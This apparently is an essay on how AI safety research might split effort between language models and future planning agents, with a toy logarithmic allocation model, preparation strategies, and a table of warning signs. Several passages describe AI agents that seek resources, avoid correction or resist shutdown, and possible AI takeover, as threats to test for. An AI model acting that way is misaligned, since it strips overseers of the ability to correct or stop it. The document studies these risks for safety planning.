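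Those who would concentrate on language models can reply that nobody knows which new design to prepare for. LeCun wants to use little reinforcement learning, Silver wants to rely on it almost entirely, and Byrnes expects an algorithm nobody has invented. If a 20% chance of a shift is split evenly among the three, each has about a 7% chance, and Christiano's factor rises from 1.25 to 15. Byrnes's best answer is that all three kinds of agent would share the problem of choosing a reward or cost. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revision of his series, centres on designing an explicit reward function. LeCun's and Silver's agents would also need a cost or reward, so a good account of what to put in it would help with all three.

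### A simple model of the choice

This model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it can show only which assumptions matter. Call the field's total effort 1. A share x goes to dedicated work on planning agents, and the rest goes to language models. A shift has probability p, and a fraction t of language-model work carries over to the new design. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of useful effort is worth the same. Success after a shift counts v times as much as success without one. The value of a split is

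V(x) = (1 − p) log(1 − x) + p v log(x + t(1 − x)).

When t = 0 and v = 1, moving a little effort to planners gains p/x and loses (1 − p)/(1 − x). At the best split, the gain equals the loss, so x = p. If a shift has a 20% chance, dedicated work should get 20% of the effort.

If some work carries over, planners get some benefit even when x = 0. The first bit of dedicated effort then gains p v (1 − t)/t and loses 1 − p, so it is worthwhile only if

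t < q, where q = p v / (1 − p + p v).

When both scenarios count equally, q is the same as p, and dedicated work deserves a share only if t is below p. With p = 0.2 and v = 4, the threshold rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. Below the threshold, setting the gain equal to the loss again gives the best share:

x = (q − t)/(1 − t).

| Fraction of language-model work that carries over (t) | Best dedicated share, both scenarios count equally | Best dedicated share, success after a shift counts four times as much |
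|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

All rows assume a 20% chance of a shift. If everyone in Byrnes's 95% works on language models, at most 5% of the field works on anything else. In the model, 5% is the right share if t is about 0.16 and success counts equally in both scenarios, or if t is about 0.47 and success after a shift counts four times as much. Nobody has measured t. It also depends on which language-model work people do, because probing and training on human preferences seem likely to carry over better than methods that rely on written principles or readable reasoning.

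Someone might set v above 1 because planners seem more likely to cause a disaster without dedicated work. Byrnes, for example, considers the dangers of AI before the shift the lesser problem. Someone with short timelines might set v below 1. If success after a shift counts only a tenth as much, because a larger field will have time to work on the problem, the best share at t = 0 falls from 20% to about 2%.

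That adjustment is a crude substitute for timing, which the model leaves out. In reality, researchers could concentrate on language models now and move later. Waiting would do little harm if planners improve over ten years, but a lot if they improve over four months.

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. If people who move from language models are only half as productive on planners, the threshold for t halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example where success after a shift counts four times as much. This is a reason to recruit people from robotics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, who would lose less productivity by working on planners.

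Safety work can also speed up development of the new design, which would raise p. The round-trip check, for example, discourages a planner from exploiting its world model, but it also makes the planner succeed more often. Byrnes complains that people developing alternatives to language models already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken about how safe their work is. Tests for wrong goals seem less likely to speed up development than better planners are, so they would be safer to start with.

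At t = 0, some dedicated work is optimal in the model even for a one in a million chance of a shift. This result arises only because the logarithm makes zero effort infinitely bad, so it isn't a reason to prepare for very unlikely designs.

### Four ways to prepare

**Work that is useful either way.** Suppose a flexible project is 90% as useful as specialised work for language models and 50% as useful as specialised work for planners. If everyone did such projects, language models would get the equivalent of 0.9 of the field's effort and planners 0.5. If the field were split 80–20 between specialists, they would get only 0.8 and 0.2, assuming that work on one didn't help with the other. Flexible work provides more in total than such a split whenever its two fractions add up to more than 1.

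Research on long-horizon reinforcement learning is a good candidate for a middle path. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a 2024 forecast that gave such training a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophic alignment problem, the highest of three sources of hidden misalignment. The paper still calls this the most worrying source, and language models have had little of this training so far. Planning agents would have the same incentives to gain resources and avoid shutdown. *My research agenda and work* takes another middle path by studying language models that developers extend with continual learning and the ability to direct their own work. It calls these the most likely route to AI that could take control, but says Byrnes's design could overtake them.

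The weakness of this option is that researchers can easily claim a method is general. A funder could ask them to try the method on a small planner as well as a language model, which would also begin to measure t.

A small standing group of thirty people could build tests for wrong goals, keep up with research on world models and train others. The field would lose at most 5% of its effort if a shift never came, and if one did, it would already have benchmarks, teachers and a literature for automated researchers to read. The group might still prepare for the wrong design, so it should work on several small agents rather than commit to LeCun's design or Silver's.

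**Early access.** AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence could let outside researchers test their agents before release, as Google DeepMind did for a small group with Genie 3. Neither company appears to have announced such an agreement. Early access would require little from the field and would replace guesses about the new designs with evidence. Agreements would have to protect the companies' trade secrets and the researchers' right to publish bad results. They would be easier to reach before the companies have a product to defend.

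Funders and laboratories could agree now on which signs would lead them to move more people and money into preparing for a shift. The signs below are suggestions.

| Sign | Why it matters | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One planner learns many different tasks and matches language models on some of their own tests | Supporters of replacement have not yet shown this | Double the standing group and test the planner for wrong goals |
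| A planner pursues one objective for days, with a world model that includes its operators | It could then gain by avoiding correction | Test for resistance to shutdown before any wider use |
| A leading developer gets most of an agent's abilities from reward or sensor data | The agent may lack values learned from human text | Stop counting results from language models as evidence about it |
| Language models stop improving for a year despite more computing power | Developers would put more effort into alternatives | Raise the estimated chance of a shift and recalculate |

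The last sign is the weakest. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that companies won't put their full effort into a new paradigm until scaling stops producing gains, which might not happen before human-level AI. A shift could also begin at a small company while language models are still improving.

Funders should state how much a sign would change their estimate. Suppose p is 0.2, and they judge a sign to be four times as likely if a shift is coming as if it isn't. The odds of a shift rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so p becomes 0.5. With t = 0.3 and both scenarios counting equally, the best share for dedicated work in the model rises from zero to 29%. In a field of 600 people, about 170 would have to change their work, and few of them could do so quickly without teachers and working experiments.

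Agreeing on how to respond to a sign of a shift is harder than choosing which sign to watch for. Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that an AI's goals drift as it learns new concepts, partly because models in 2025 were poor at learning unfamiliar tasks on the spot. They recommended watching this ability but didn't specify what level should change the plan. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which is a good reason to look at that risk again. In Byrnes's view, a visible sign might come only months before superintelligence. If there is a real chance he is right, the standing group has to start work before any signs appear.
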